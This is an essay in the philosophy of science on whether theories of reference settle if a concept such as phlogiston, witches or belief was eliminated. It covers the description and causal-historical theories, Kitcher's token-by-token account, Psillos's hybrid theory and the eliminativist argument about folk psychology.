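# Whether a theory of reference decides if a concept was eliminated

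## What it means to say that a concept was eliminated

When people discover that a theory was badly wrong, they may conclude that the things it was about never existed, or that those things exist and the theory misdescribed them. Well into the sixteenth century, most educated Europeans believed that the stars sat on a sphere that turned around the Earth once a day. Astronomers have since given up that belief, along with most of what people then thought about the nature of stars, but nobody concluded that there are no stars. People also used to blame witches for local disasters. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe how people gradually found better explanations for those disasters and decided that witches did not exist.

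*Elimination* is the verdict that a term refers to nothing, so the supposed thing never existed. *Retention* is the verdict that the term's referent, the thing it picks out, exists but the old theory misdescribed it. The philosopher Steven Savitt drew much the same distinction in 1974, between "ontologically radical" and "ontologically conservative" changes of theory (an ontology is an account of what there is). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, some earlier writers on the mind had wavered between the two verdicts, claiming sometimes that there are no mental states, only brain states, and sometimes that there are mental states, which are brain states.

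Much of the argument about elimination has concerned the mind. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland called common-sense psychology a radically false theory and expected neuroscience to displace its ontology, including beliefs and desires. Stephen Stich argued along similar lines in the 1980s, but in the 1990s he came to doubt that anyone could infer from a theory's failure that the things it posits don't exist. His doubts apply to any term from a discredited theory.

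### Four events that are easy to run together

Someone who says that a concept was eliminated may mean that a theory turned out false, that a word fell out of use, that a concept changed, or that a thing turned out not to exist. Several of these often happen together, but each can happen without the others.

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced most of them to a bacterium. Doctors changed their theory of what causes ulcers but kept the concept. They still use the word for a sore in the stomach lining, and patients still have ulcers.

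A science can stop using a word without concluding that what it named does not exist. Chemists who write "mercury" instead of "quicksilver" have not thereby learned anything new about the metal. A science can also have no use for a word that remains in the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "weed", a category that depends on what people want in their gardens and cuts across the kinds botanists recognise. Botany does not need the category, but weeds still exist. Wodak (2021), in *Of Witches and White Folks*, makes a parallel point about the word "race". Philosophers often define the proposal to stop using it so that it includes the claim that races do not exist, but Wodak argues that these are separate matters. Someone could think that races exist and that most everyday talk of race is wrong. Someone else could deny that races exist but want to keep the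 talk, because ideas about race still shape social life.

A concept can change by vote, as "planet" did in 2006 when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excludes Pluto. No theory of Pluto had failed, the word "planet" stayed in use, and Pluto itself did not change. More often a concept changes because a theory has failed, as when physicists came to identify light with a form of electromagnetic radiation. They corrected much of the old conception of light, but they never concluded that light did not exist.

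Examples of a thing that turned out not to exist without any theory turning out false are harder to find. The clearest are probably individual objects. Charts showed a Sandy Island in the Coral Sea until 2012, when an Australian research ship sailed to the spot and found open water. Nobody had to revise a theory of islands or the concept of an island, and people still use the name, mostly to describe the mistake. If any false belief counts as a false theory, then the belief in Sandy Island was one, and a theory turns out false whenever something people believed in turns out not to exist. But a theory can also turn out false when the thing it describes does exist, as the ulcers show.

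Witches are a mixed case. The theory of witchcraft is false and there are no witches, but the word is still in daily use, and people can still use the witch-hunters' concept to deny that it applies to anyone. Some people today call themselves witches and mean that they practise a certain religion. They exist, but that doesn't vindicate the witch-hunters, because the word now has a second sense, and a change like this can make an elimination look like a retention.

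### What the failure of a theory leaves open

The amount of error in a theory cannot by itself settle whether the things it describes exist, even if the falsity of the theory of witches seems enough to show that there were no witches. Ramsey and colleagues remark that Ptolemy's astronomy was very wrong about what planets are and how they move, but that it would be something of a joke to say that Copernicus and Galileo had shown his planets not to exist. Astronomers who gave up his theory kept the planets but dropped the crystal spheres that had supposedly carried them round.

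The theory of heat is a closer comparison. Physicists now understand temperature as the average kinetic energy of molecules and say that it is real. They also replaced caloric, the fluid that earlier theorists took heat to be, with the motion of molecules, but they say that caloric never existed. Ramsey and colleagues asked why physicists did not instead conclude that caloric is molecular motion and that its discoverers had been mistaken about several of its properties. They asked the same kind of question about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies release, and found nothing in the philosophy of science close to a plausible general answer. They advised looking in the new theory for something that one might identify with the old posit, and eliminating the posit if everything there seems "deeply and fundamentally different". They admitted that nobody has a measure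 of such difference, so the conclusion is bound to be a "judgment call".

If a theory was badly wrong, what decides whether we should say "there was no such thing" or "we were wrong about it"?

Whether a concept was eliminated may be only a judgment call, but that would be an unsatisfying conclusion. For example, one person can say that Zeus's thunderbolts never existed and that there were only electrical discharges. Another can say that the Greeks were talking about electrical discharges but had mistaken beliefs about where they came from. The two may agree about everything that happens in a thunderstorm, so if only one of them is right, something other than the facts about thunderstorms must make it so.

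### Reference, extension and theoretical terms

Many philosophers have explained elimination in terms of *reference*, the relation between a word and what it picks out. "Queen Elizabeth I" refers to one woman and "Queen Elizabeth II" to another. A predicate's *extension* is all the things it is true of, so the extension of "is a sheep" is all sheep, past, present and future. These examples come from Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), which also describes elimination in these terms. To say that there are no witches is to say that the predicate "is a witch" is true of nobody, that is, that its extension is empty. Most people in the dispute took this translation for granted, but Stich later came to think that it needs a defence that nobody has given.

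If the translation is sound, the question about Zeus's thunderbolts becomes a question about the phrase "Zeus's thunderbolts", and we should be able to answer it with a general theory of how words get their referents.

Most of the words that cause trouble are *theoretical terms*, such as "electron" and "gene", whose meaning comes at least partly from their place in a theory. Defining them as words for what nobody can observe requires a distinction between observation and theory. Rudolf Carnap, who did much to make that distinction standard, conceded that he could not draw it sharply, as the entry *Theoretical Terms in Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. David Lewis, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), avoided the problem by asking only which theory introduced a term. The theory need not be scientific. "Witch" plausibly gets much of its meaning from popular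 beliefs about what witches do and how to recognise them.

A child can learn the word "sheep" by being shown a sheep, but people have to learn "gene" along with claims about what genes do. If enough of those claims turned out false, it would be unclear how the word could still refer to anything.

### Two theories of reference

On the *description theory*, a term refers to whatever satisfies all or enough of the descriptions associated with it. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke set out a version for proper names in order to attack it. On that version, a name refers to an object if most of what a speaker believes about the name's bearer, weighted by importance, is true of that object and no other. If no single object fits, the name refers to nothing. For a theoretical term, the descriptions come from the theory, so if the theory is false enough, its terms refer to nothing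 and its concepts are eliminated. How false it must be depends on how many descriptions count as enough. If all of them had to be true, "star" would have referred to nothing in the sixteenth century, because some of what people then believed about stars was false.

Kripke's best-known objection to the description theory is a made-up story about the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no consistent and usable list of axioms yields every arithmetical truth). Many people know nothing else about him. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually proved the theorem, and that after Schmidt's death his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. On the description theory, someone who knows Gödel only as the prover of the theorem has been referring to Schmidt, because Schmidt fits the description. Kripke thought it obvious that such a person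 refers to Gödel and has a false belief about him. Most philosophers agreed, though later surveys found many people who do not.

Kripke also considers a version of the story that bears more directly on elimination. In this version, nobody proved the theorem. Atoms scattered at random happened to form the proof on a sheet of paper while Gödel was standing nearby. No one fits the description, but Kripke says the name "Gödel" may still refer to Gödel. He compares this case to that of the prophet Jonah. He reports that biblical scholars think Jonah existed, but not because they believe a big fish swallowed somebody. Even if every familiar description of Jonah were false of everyone who ever lived, the name "Jonah" could still refer to a real person.

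Philosophers now call Kripke's alternative to the description theory the *causal-historical theory*. A name is first given in what Kripke calls a baptism, as when parents name a baby or an astronomer points at a light in the sky and names it. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Later speakers therefore refer to the person or thing originally named, even if they cannot describe it or describe it wrongly. The namers themselves may also be wrong about what they named. Kripke's example is "Phosphorus", a name for the morning star. People took it to be a star, but it is the planet Venus, and the name refers to Venus anyway.

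Hilary Putnam extended the theory from names of people to words for kinds of stuff, which makes it more relevant to "caloric". In *Meaning and Reference* (1973) he imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes and oceans hold a liquid that people cannot tell from water under normal conditions. It has a complicated chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet had the chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam held that the word "water" on Earth nevertheless applied to H₂O in 1750, just as it did in 1950, and never to XYZ. Speakers on Earth had attached the word to the liquid around them, for example by pointing at a glass of it, and the word covered whatever was the same liquid as that sample. Chemists still had to find out what made something the same liquid. In 1750 they generally thought water was an element. On Putnam's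 account they were wrong about water, but their word still referred to it.

Defenders of the description theory can answer these cases by enlarging the description. If "water" means something like "the liquid that fills the lakes around here", XYZ no longer qualifies. Ordinary examples will not decide between the two theories, because "cat" refers to cats on both. Stich observes in *Replies to Critics* (2009) that it took examples like Gödel and Twin Earth to show where the theories differ.

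The causal-historical theory is also incomplete. Kripke said he was offering a better picture and had no exact conditions to give. A causal chain may run from the name "Santa Claus" back to a real saint, yet children who use the name today probably do not refer to him. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and now names an island. Michael Devitt, who developed the theory further, dealt with such problems by allowing a name to be "grounded" in its bearer many times, in later encounters as well as at the naming (*Historical–causal theories*, 1998). That helps to explain how a name can shift to a new bearer, but it also means that somebody has to work out which encounters count.

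According to *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009), the description theory implies that a term is empty if nothing comes close to fitting its description, while on the causal-historical theory the referent may not fit the description at all. For a term from a failed theory, the description theory therefore favours elimination and the causal-historical theory favours retention, even when everyone agrees on what the old theory got wrong.

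Even "witch" is a less clear case of elimination than it seemed. Nobody has the powers that witches supposedly had, so on the description theory the word applies to no one. But witch-hunters pointed at actual people and called them witches. Wodak notes that on some plausible approaches to meaning the word does refer, perhaps to people whom others regard as having magical powers. There would then have been witches, and the witch-hunters would have been wrong about what witches could do.

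A causal-historical theorist can resist this result, because the theory allows a baptism by description. Kripke suggests that the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune this way, as the planet causing certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets, before anyone had identified it through a telescope. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. No such planet existed, so "Vulcan" is an empty name on either theory. On the causal-historical theory, whether "witch" is also empty depends on how the word was introduced, which few people who say that there are no witches have looked into. If people introduced it for whoever was causing harm by magic, it is empty for the same reason as "Vulcan". It is not empty if they introduced it for certain of their neighbours and the stories about magic came later.

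## How theories of reference judge phlogiston

Phlogiston is a better test case than witchcraft because eighteenth-century chemists left detailed records of how they used the word, and nobody now disputes the chemistry. Most philosophers who write about phlogiston assume that it never existed. *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat 2025) gives "phlogiston" as an example of a central term, from one of the best theories of its time, that seems to refer to nothing real. Anyone whose theory of reference implies that the word names something therefore needs to explain that result.

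### The chemistry of burning

Early in the eighteenth century, the German chemist Georg Stahl taught that everything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it into the air when it burns. On this theory, wood turned to ash because it lost its phlogiston, and a metal heated in air lost its phlogiston and became a powder called a *calx*. Chemists could turn a calx back into metal by heating it with charcoal. Charcoal burns almost entirely away, so it seemed to consist mostly of phlogiston, and they thought it passed this phlogiston to the calx. They also thought a candle under a jar went out because the air could absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston.

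In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on the red calx of mercury and collected a gas. The calx had turned into mercury without charcoal, the usual source of phlogiston, so Priestley concluded that it had taken phlogiston from the air. Air without phlogiston could absorb more of it, which he thought explained why things burned so well in the new gas. He named the gas "dephlogisticated air". Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, quotes Priestley's estimate that it was "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning.

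Antoine Lavoisier explained the same experiments by reversing the exchange. A burning body takes in oxygen, the gas that Priestley had collected. A calx is a compound of a metal with oxygen, and charcoal turns it back into metal by removing the oxygen. The candle under the jar goes out when too little oxygen remains. Chang notes in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010) that many arguments against phlogiston, starting with Lavoisier's own, have focused on weight. The combined products of burning weigh more than the body that burned, so the body must have taken something in.

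Chemists of the time also made hydrogen, which they called "inflammable air", by pouring acid on a metal or passing steam over hot iron. Kitcher (1978), in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, points out that Priestley and another chemist, Richard Kirwan, believed for a time that this gas was phlogiston.

### The description theory, with an "all" rule and a "most" rule

Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis worked out an exact form of the description theory for theoretical terms, which Papineau (1996) sets out in *Theory-Dependent Terms*. Take a term F, and let T(F) be all the assumptions containing F that help to define it. Now replace F with the variable x wherever it occurs. The result, T(x), is a sentence with a gap in it, such as "burning bodies release x, and metals contain x". The definition of F is then:

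F =df (ιx)(T(x))

The sign "=df" means "is by definition", and "ιx" (Greek iota and x) means "the only x such that". Phlogiston is therefore the only thing of which those assumptions about phlogiston are true. If nothing fits T(x), or several things do, F refers to nothing.

T(x) may contain other new words from the same theory. A definition of "phlogiston" that mentioned dephlogisticated air would be circular, because chemists explained that phrase in terms of phlogiston. Lewis solved this by replacing all the new terms, F₁ to Fₙ, at once with the variables x₁ to xₙ. F₁ then refers to the first member of the only sequence of things that fits T(x₁, …, xₙ), F₂ to the second, and so on. Words that people already understood, such as "burn" and "charcoal", stay in place because the definition could not single anything out without them.

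A chemist can accept such a definition without believing the theory. Papineau observes that someone who stops believing in phlogiston can go on using the word with its old meaning to say that there is none. Elimination depends on the word keeping that meaning, because if the meaning changed whenever people gave up the theory, "there is no phlogiston" would not contradict anything Stahl said.

As it stands, the definition requires every claim in T to be true of the referent. Under this rule, the word "star" would have referred to nothing in the sixteenth century, and Stich warns that the same would probably be true of the terms of every theory we now accept. In 1972 Lewis proposed requiring only "most" of the claims to be true. On his rule, a term refers to the only thing, if there is one, of which more than half the claims are true. If there are five claims, at least three must be true of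 it.

The table below is only an illustration. It simplifies what phlogiston theorists believed into five claims and lists four candidates that a modern chemist might offer as the referent.

| Claim about phlogiston | Oxygen | Air without its oxygen | Hydrogen | Electrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every burning body releases it into the air | no | no | no | no |
| 2. All metals contain it | no | no | no | yes |
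| 3. A metal gives it up in turning into a calx | no | no | no | yes |
| 4. Adding it to a hot calx can produce the metal | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5. A candle goes out in air that is full of it | no | yes | yes | no |
| Claims satisfied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Passes the "all" rule (5 of 5) | no | no | no | no |
| Passes the "most" rule (3 of 5) | no | no | no | yes |

Some of these entries are generous. Metal atoms give up electrons to oxygen atoms when a calx forms, but the electrons stay in the calx, so claim 1 is false of them. Smelters make aluminium from its oxide with an electric current, which supplies electrons, so claim 4 is true of electrons at least in that case. Hydrogen also satisfies claim 4 for many metals. Priestley made lead by heating its calx in inflammable air, which helped persuade him that the gas was phlogiston.

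Under the "all" rule, nothing qualifies, so phlogiston never existed. Under the "most" rule, the word refers to electrons, and Stahl was wrong about where they go when something burns. Few people would accept that result. Hricko (2016) argues in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'* that it would be "Whiggish" to say the word sometimes referred to free electrons, meaning that this would distort the past by reading later science into it.

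The result also depends on how the claims are counted. Claims 2 and 3 could just as well be a single claim, that metals contain phlogiston and lose it when they turn into a calx. Electrons would then satisfy two of the four claims rather than most of them, and phlogiston would again count as eliminated, though nothing about burning had changed. Papineau mentions the difficulty of counting a theory's assumptions as one reason to doubt Lewis's rule. Another is that the rule gives every assumption the same weight. He suggests ranking assumptions by how much they contribute to the definition, and letting a term refer to whatever gets a reasonably high score. He admits that "reasonably high" is vague, but argues that such vagueness is usually harmless.

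Weighting the claims does help to rule out electrons as the referent of "phlogiston". According to Kitcher, the whole theory developed from the idea that burning bodies emit something. So if claim 1 counts for five points and each of the others for one, electrons score three out of nine. This seems the right way to treat Stahl's theory, but the result then depends mostly on the weights, and another historian could reasonably assign different ones.

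### What a causal chain leaves undecided

On the causal-historical theory, "phlogiston" may refer to something even though every candidate fits the claims badly, because chemists attached the word to something and later chemists took it over from them. Critics disagree about what that something was. Stich suggests that phlogiston would be the stuff we now call oxygen, about which earlier chemists had many false beliefs. Papineau says the word would refer to de-oxygenated gas. He counts this as a reason to reject the causal-historical theory, since he thinks the word refers to nothing.

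Both answers could come from the same scene. Suppose that Stahl watched a candle go out under a jar and introduced a word for whatever had made it burn. Oxygen made it burn, but so did the wax and the heat of the match. Suppose instead that he introduced a word for what the candle had put into the air. The closest thing to that in the jar is air that has lost much of its oxygen. Both the oxygen and the stale air helped to cause what Stahl saw, and therefore what he said, so we could not tell from a complete list of causes which of them he had named.

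Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the *qua problem*, from the Latin word for "as". Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science* (2007) gives the example of a tiger. Someone who points at a tiger to introduce a word is also pointing at a Siberian tiger, a feline and a mammal. The animal itself does not determine whether she has named it as a tiger or as a mammal, so it does not determine which other animals the word applies to.

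Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, determines what a word refers to by looking at how the speaker would go on to use it. The person who introduced "tiger" would refuse to apply it to many other mammals, so it is not a word for mammals. By the same test, "phlogiston" does not refer to oxygen, because Stahl would probably have refused to use the word for something he knew entered burning bodies. He would probably also have refused to use it for air that had merely lost an ingredient, which rules out stale air.

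However, the test uses Stahl's beliefs about phlogiston to rule them out, and the causal-historical theory was attractive because it allowed a speaker's beliefs to be badly wrong without affecting reference. The test might go wrong for "water" too. A chemist in 1750 who was sure that water was an element might have refused to apply the word to a compound of two gases, yet Putnam held that the chemist's word referred to H₂O all along. Anyone who uses the test has to say which refusals count as evidence about what a word refers to.

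Berent Enç, Robert Nola, Frederick Kroon and others argued that the causal theory cannot explain how "phlogiston" fails to refer, because oxygen was present whenever chemists saw something burn. Raatikainen replies that they misunderstood the theory. On Raatikainen's reading, the chain that matters connects later speakers to earlier ones, and nobody ever required a further causal link from the first speaker to the thing named. If chemists introduced "phlogiston" by description, it can fail to refer, as Le Verrier's "Vulcan" does.

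He compares "phlogiston" to "Jack the Ripper", which Kripke took to mean roughly whoever committed all or most of a certain series of murders. If each murder turned out to have a different culprit, we could conclude that there was no Jack the Ripper. "Phlogiston" would similarly mean "the substance emitted in combustion", but burning bodies give off different things, and no single substance comes out of all of them.

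This reading has historical support. Kitcher reports that Stahl defined phlogiston as what bodies emit in combustion, and that later chemists repeated the definition. If that definition fixed the word's reference, a causal-historical theorist can agree with almost everyone else that phlogiston never existed. But people also write definitions to record what they believe about something they have already named. If an eighteenth-century textbook defined water as an element, we would not conclude that its author was writing about nothing. To apply the theory, we need to know whether Stahl's definition fixed the reference or recorded a belief, and we may not be able to tell from its wording.

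### Kitcher's token-by-token theory

If "phlogiston" refers to nothing, it is hard to see how "dephlogisticated air" could refer to anything. Chemists used the phrase as short for the substance left when all the phlogiston is removed from air. Kitcher remarks that this should then be no better than "the result of removing the philosopher's stone from air". Yet Priestley kept mice alive in the gas and then breathed it himself, reporting that his breast "felt peculiarly light and easy for some time afterwards". He was surely talking about something, and what he said about it may well have been true.

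Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had used cases like this to argue that nobody can translate the language of an overthrown theory into that of its successor. Kitcher thinks that they, and most of their opponents, were wrong to look for one referent per word. He distinguishes a word from its *tokens*, the individual occasions when someone says or writes it. His example is Eustacia Evergreen, a famous millionairess who hires an impostor to take over her public life in a new town. A neighbour who promises to introduce a guest to the celebrated Eustacia Evergreen refers to the millionairess, but another who says that Eustacia has invited them skiing refers to the impostor. No single rule of the form "'Eustacia Evergreen' refers to …" is correct for both tokens.

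To find the referent of a token, Kitcher looks for its *initiating event*, in which someone either came into contact with the referent or singled it out by description. If several events are candidates, he chooses the one that best explains why the speaker said what he did. He calls the set of events that can initiate a community's tokens of a word the word's *reference potential*, and proposes that a scientific concept changes when its reference potential does. The reference potential of "dephlogisticated air" at first contained only Stahl's description of phlogiston. After 1774 it also contained encounters with the gas from the red calx.

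In a later book, which Bishop and Stich (1998) quote in *The Flight to Reference*, Kitcher sorts tokens into three *modes of reference*:

- In the *descriptive* mode, the speaker mainly intends to pick out whatever fits a certain description. Priestley sometimes used "dephlogisticated air" for the substance left when one removes from the air what burning bodies emit. Those tokens refer to nothing.
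- In the *baptismal* mode, the speaker mainly intends to pick out something that is present. When Priestley meant the gas that he and the mice were breathing, he referred to oxygen.
- In the *conformist* mode, the speaker intends to follow other people's usage or her own earlier usage. The referent is whatever that usage picked out, through a chain that ends in a description or a baptism. Someone who had never seen the gas and merely passed on Priestley's report about the mice would refer to oxygen in this way.

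The same applies to "phlogiston" itself. Once Priestley and Kirwan had decided that inflammable air was phlogiston, they recorded its properties under that name, and Kitcher finds Priestley doing so in letters from the early 1780s. On these occasions the word referred to hydrogen. Hricko accepts this reading, though he rejects the electron one. Priestley had hydrogen in his apparatus and called it phlogiston, whereas nobody in his day knew of electrons.

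Some phrases containing "phlogiston" seem to have had a use of their own. Phlogiston theorists ranked metals by how easily they burned, calling one "richer in phlogiston" than another. Kitcher would translate this as "has a greater affinity for oxygen". The ranking was largely sound even though the metals contained no phlogiston. Schurz defends a general theorem about such cases. If one theory replaces another and both were successful with the same phenomena, then under certain conditions the expressions responsible for the old theory's success correspond to expressions in the new one. He illustrates the theorem with phlogiston and oxygen, and speaks of "indirect reference". This correspondence seems weaker than retention, since "richer in phlogiston" can have a modern counterpart even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

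Kitcher argues that Priestley is not to blame for putting an old name on a new gas, because nobody could be careful enough to avoid the problem. If Priestley had invented a new name for the gas in his first jar, he would have needed another for the second jar, because reusing the first name would assume that heating the red calx always produces the same gas. Scientists have to make such assumptions to use general words at all, and some of them turn out to be false.

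A more serious worry is that Priestley did not think he was using the phrase in two ways. He believed that the gas in the jar was air without phlogiston, so when he intended to speak of one, he also intended to speak of the other. In many cases it is still clear which intention mattered more. He had watched the mice do well, and he would have reported it whatever he thought about phlogiston. But suppose he had written, "Dephlogisticated air supports burning so well because it contains no phlogiston." The claim about burning comes from his experiments, but the explanation comes from Stahl. Kitcher concedes that two hypotheses about a token may explain it equally well, and that his method cannot then choose between them. Bishop and Stich separately object that Kitcher never shows that the relation he describes is reference.

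If Kitcher is right, whether "phlogiston" referred to anything depends on whose utterance we mean. On this view, Stahl referred to nothing when he spoke of phlogiston. But when Priestley wrote to a friend about the phlogiston he had just prepared, he referred to hydrogen and was wrong about its role in burning. We would therefore tell Stahl that there was no such thing, but tell Priestley that he was wrong about it.

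### Causal theories with a descriptive condition

Other philosophers have wanted a rule that applies to the word as a whole, and that leaves "phlogiston" empty without also emptying "electron". Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues that only a hybrid of the causal and description theories can account for theoretical terms that fail to refer. Nola and Stathis Psillos have proposed hybrids too. Hao gives Psillos's version from 2012, which in a slightly compressed form is:

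t refers to x if and only if x causes φ and D(x)

Under one kind of theory, a scientific term refers to something only if that thing helps to cause the phenomena the term was introduced to explain, and does so in roughly the way the term's users described. Scientists introduced "phlogiston" to explain burning, and described it as something like a substance that leaves the burning body and passes into the air. Oxygen helps to cause burning, but it moves from the air into the burning body, so it does not fit the description. Nothing else that causes burning fits it either, so on this theory "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

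Beliefs that are not part of D(x) can be false without preventing the term from referring. This is the advantage over the description theory, on which all of the scientific theory's central claims help to fix the referent. But it is hard to decide how much to put into D(x), and Hao reports that Psillos himself regards this as the most serious problem for his account. If D(x) includes too much, nothing will satisfy it. Early researchers believed that an electron always has a definite position and momentum, which quantum mechanics later contradicted. Had they included that belief in D(x), "electron" would refer to nothing. If D(x) is too thin, "phlogiston" will again refer to oxygen. Changing "leaves the burning body and passes into the air" to "passes between the burning body and the air" would be enough to cause this.

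The direction may not have to be part of the description. Physicists once took electric current in a wire to be something that flowed from positive to negative. When they later found that electrons move the other way, nobody concluded that there was no electric current. A defender of Psillos could answer that emission was the central idea of the phlogiston theory, whereas little in the theory of electricity depended on the current's direction. I think this is a fair answer, but it brings back the question of which claims are central, which was already a problem for the description theory.

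Psillos argues that scientists are generally careful to associate enough description with a term to single out its referent, but not so much that the term could not survive a change of theory. Hao replies that the physicists who first worked with electrons were not this careful, since they firmly associated the word with several properties that electrons turned out to lack. Putnam had earlier proposed that if a past scientist's description fails because of a mistaken belief, we should give them the benefit of the doubt and assume that they would have accepted a reasonable reformulation of it. Putnam held that this lets Niels Bohr's early use of "electron" refer, but not "phlogiston", because a reformulation that made "phlogiston" refer to oxygen would be unreasonable. Hao agrees with both verdicts but objects that Putnam gives no way to tell a reasonable reformulation from an unreasonable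 one.

On Cummiskey's view, as Hao describes it, we can believe that a rough early description picked out something real if later scientists developed it further within a successful theory. This separates electrons from phlogiston well enough, but it means nobody in 1774 could have known whether "phlogiston" referred.

Hao proposes including the experimental set-up in the description. Priestley referred to oxygen when he pointed to his jar, because he had isolated it by a method that chemists can still use. A description of what he did with the red calx remains true however much of his theory is false. The proposal works well for "dephlogisticated air", but Stahl had no comparable procedure for isolating phlogiston. When Priestley and Kirwan thought they had one, it produced hydrogen.

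In the 1980s, Kroon and Lewis also developed *causal descriptivism*, which is easy to confuse with these hybrids. On that view, speakers associate "phlogiston" with the description "the entity that stands in relation R to my current use of the word 'phlogiston'", where R is whatever relation the causal theorist favours. Raatikainen points out that this cannot help with phlogiston. If "phlogiston" refers to oxygen on the causal theory, it also refers to oxygen on causal descriptivism, because the description uses the same relation.

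### The verdicts

| Theory of reference | What "phlogiston" refers to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Description theory, "all" rule | nothing | elimination |
| Description theory, "most" rule | electrons on the five illustrative claims; nothing if claims 2 and 3 count as one | depends on how one counts |
| Causal-historical theory, as Stich applies it | oxygen | retention |
| Causal-historical theory, as Papineau applies it | de-oxygenated gas | retention |
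| Causal-historical theory, as Raatikainen applies it | nothing, because chemists introduced the word by description | elimination |
| Kitcher's token-by-token theory | nothing in Stahl's use; hydrogen in some of Priestley's and Kirwan's | differs between utterances |
| Psillos's hybrid theory | nothing, if D(x) includes the direction of travel | elimination |

Experiments on burning would not help us choose between these rows, because the chemistry is the same in all of them. Burning bodies take up oxygen from the air, and no single substance is given off by all of them. A calx is a metal combined with oxygen, and charcoal turns it back into metal by removing the oxygen. Priestley's mice were breathing oxygen, and the gas that he and Kirwan took for phlogiston was hydrogen.

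## The dispute over whether beliefs exist

Philosophers still disagree about the facts when they argue over beliefs, whereas the only remaining dispute about phlogiston is over the word. *Folk psychology* is the everyday set of assumptions people use to explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. Philosophers call these states *propositional attitudes* because each is an attitude to something that can be true or false. For example, someone can believe, hope or fear that it will rain. *Eliminativism* is the claim that beliefs and desires do not exist.

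If eliminativists are right, a great deal of what people say about each other is false. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, give the example of historians asking whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would be a useful strategic move. According to eliminativists, neither answer can be correct, since nobody has ever wanted or thought anything.

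### The eliminativist argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Folk psychology is a theory, and "belief" is one of its theoretical terms.
2. Folk psychology is seriously false.
3. The terms of seriously false theories refer to nothing.
4. So "belief" refers to nothing.
5. So there are no beliefs.

Some eliminativists seem to conclude that there are no beliefs directly from the prediction that a finished science of the mind will not mention them. But Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), points out that tables and chairs can be missing from a scientific list of what exists without our having to deny that they exist.

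Many people would object to step 1, because they do not seem to be theorising when they say what they believe. Churchland replies that folk psychology has laws, just as physics does. For example, someone who fears that *p* wants *p* to be false. Someone who believes that *p*, and that *q* is true if *p* is, will believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction. These laws use "believes that *p*" as physics uses "has a mass of *n*", with propositions in place of numbers.

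In 1956 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars explained how a theory could come to feel like direct observation. He made up a story about prehistoric people who can talk only about public objects, until one of them, Jones, suggests that silent inner episodes, rather like speech, cause intelligent behaviour. His neighbours apply the theory to one another and later learn to report their own "thoughts" without observing their own behaviour. If the story were true, people would talk about their minds exactly as we do, and Jones's theory might still be false. So seeming to notice our own beliefs does not prove that we have any.

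Stich and Ravenscroft find a different problem with step 1. "Folk psychology" can mean the claims implicit in everyday talk about the mind, or it can mean whatever people have in their heads that lets them predict one another. The latter might be a skill that makes no claims and so could not be false. Eliminativists therefore do better to attack the claims implicit in everyday talk.

Churchland gives three reasons for thinking that folk psychology may be seriously false. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how infants learn before they can speak. It has barely improved since Sophocles, and people have stopped applying it to the wind and the sea, which they once thought could be angry. Finally, its categories show no sign of fitting those of neuroscience, which reminds him of alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

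The point about sleep is weak, because a theory can fail to cover a subject without being wrong about anything. Churchland admits that such failures do not yet show that folk psychology is false, and he concludes only that it is a serious candidate for elimination. His opponents answer that no rival theory predicts what people will do nearly as well. To make step 2 convincing, an eliminativist would need to show that some specific implication of folk psychology is false.

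### Inspector Clouseau's inference

In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues argued that people ordinarily assume beliefs are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states that help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. They called this assumption *propositional modularity*. A state is semantically interpretable if it has a content, such as that dogs have fur. It is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it while everything else stays the same. For instance, we can easily imagine that Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

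In their main example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, and we would ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which he used. Perhaps he thought only of the train, or only of the hotel, or perhaps he used both beliefs.

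Ramsey and colleagues argued that this assumption is false of some *connectionist networks*. These consist of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit computes a number from the numbers that reach it, and training adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right outputs. They trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. It had sixteen input units, four "hidden" units between input and output, and one output unit. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not among the sixteen.

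No part of Network A stores only the information that dogs have fur. The same few dozen connection strengths store all sixteen sentences, and each answer depends on many of them. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". B differed from A in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new sentence in particular. If networks stored sentences separately, B should have been much like A with one item added.

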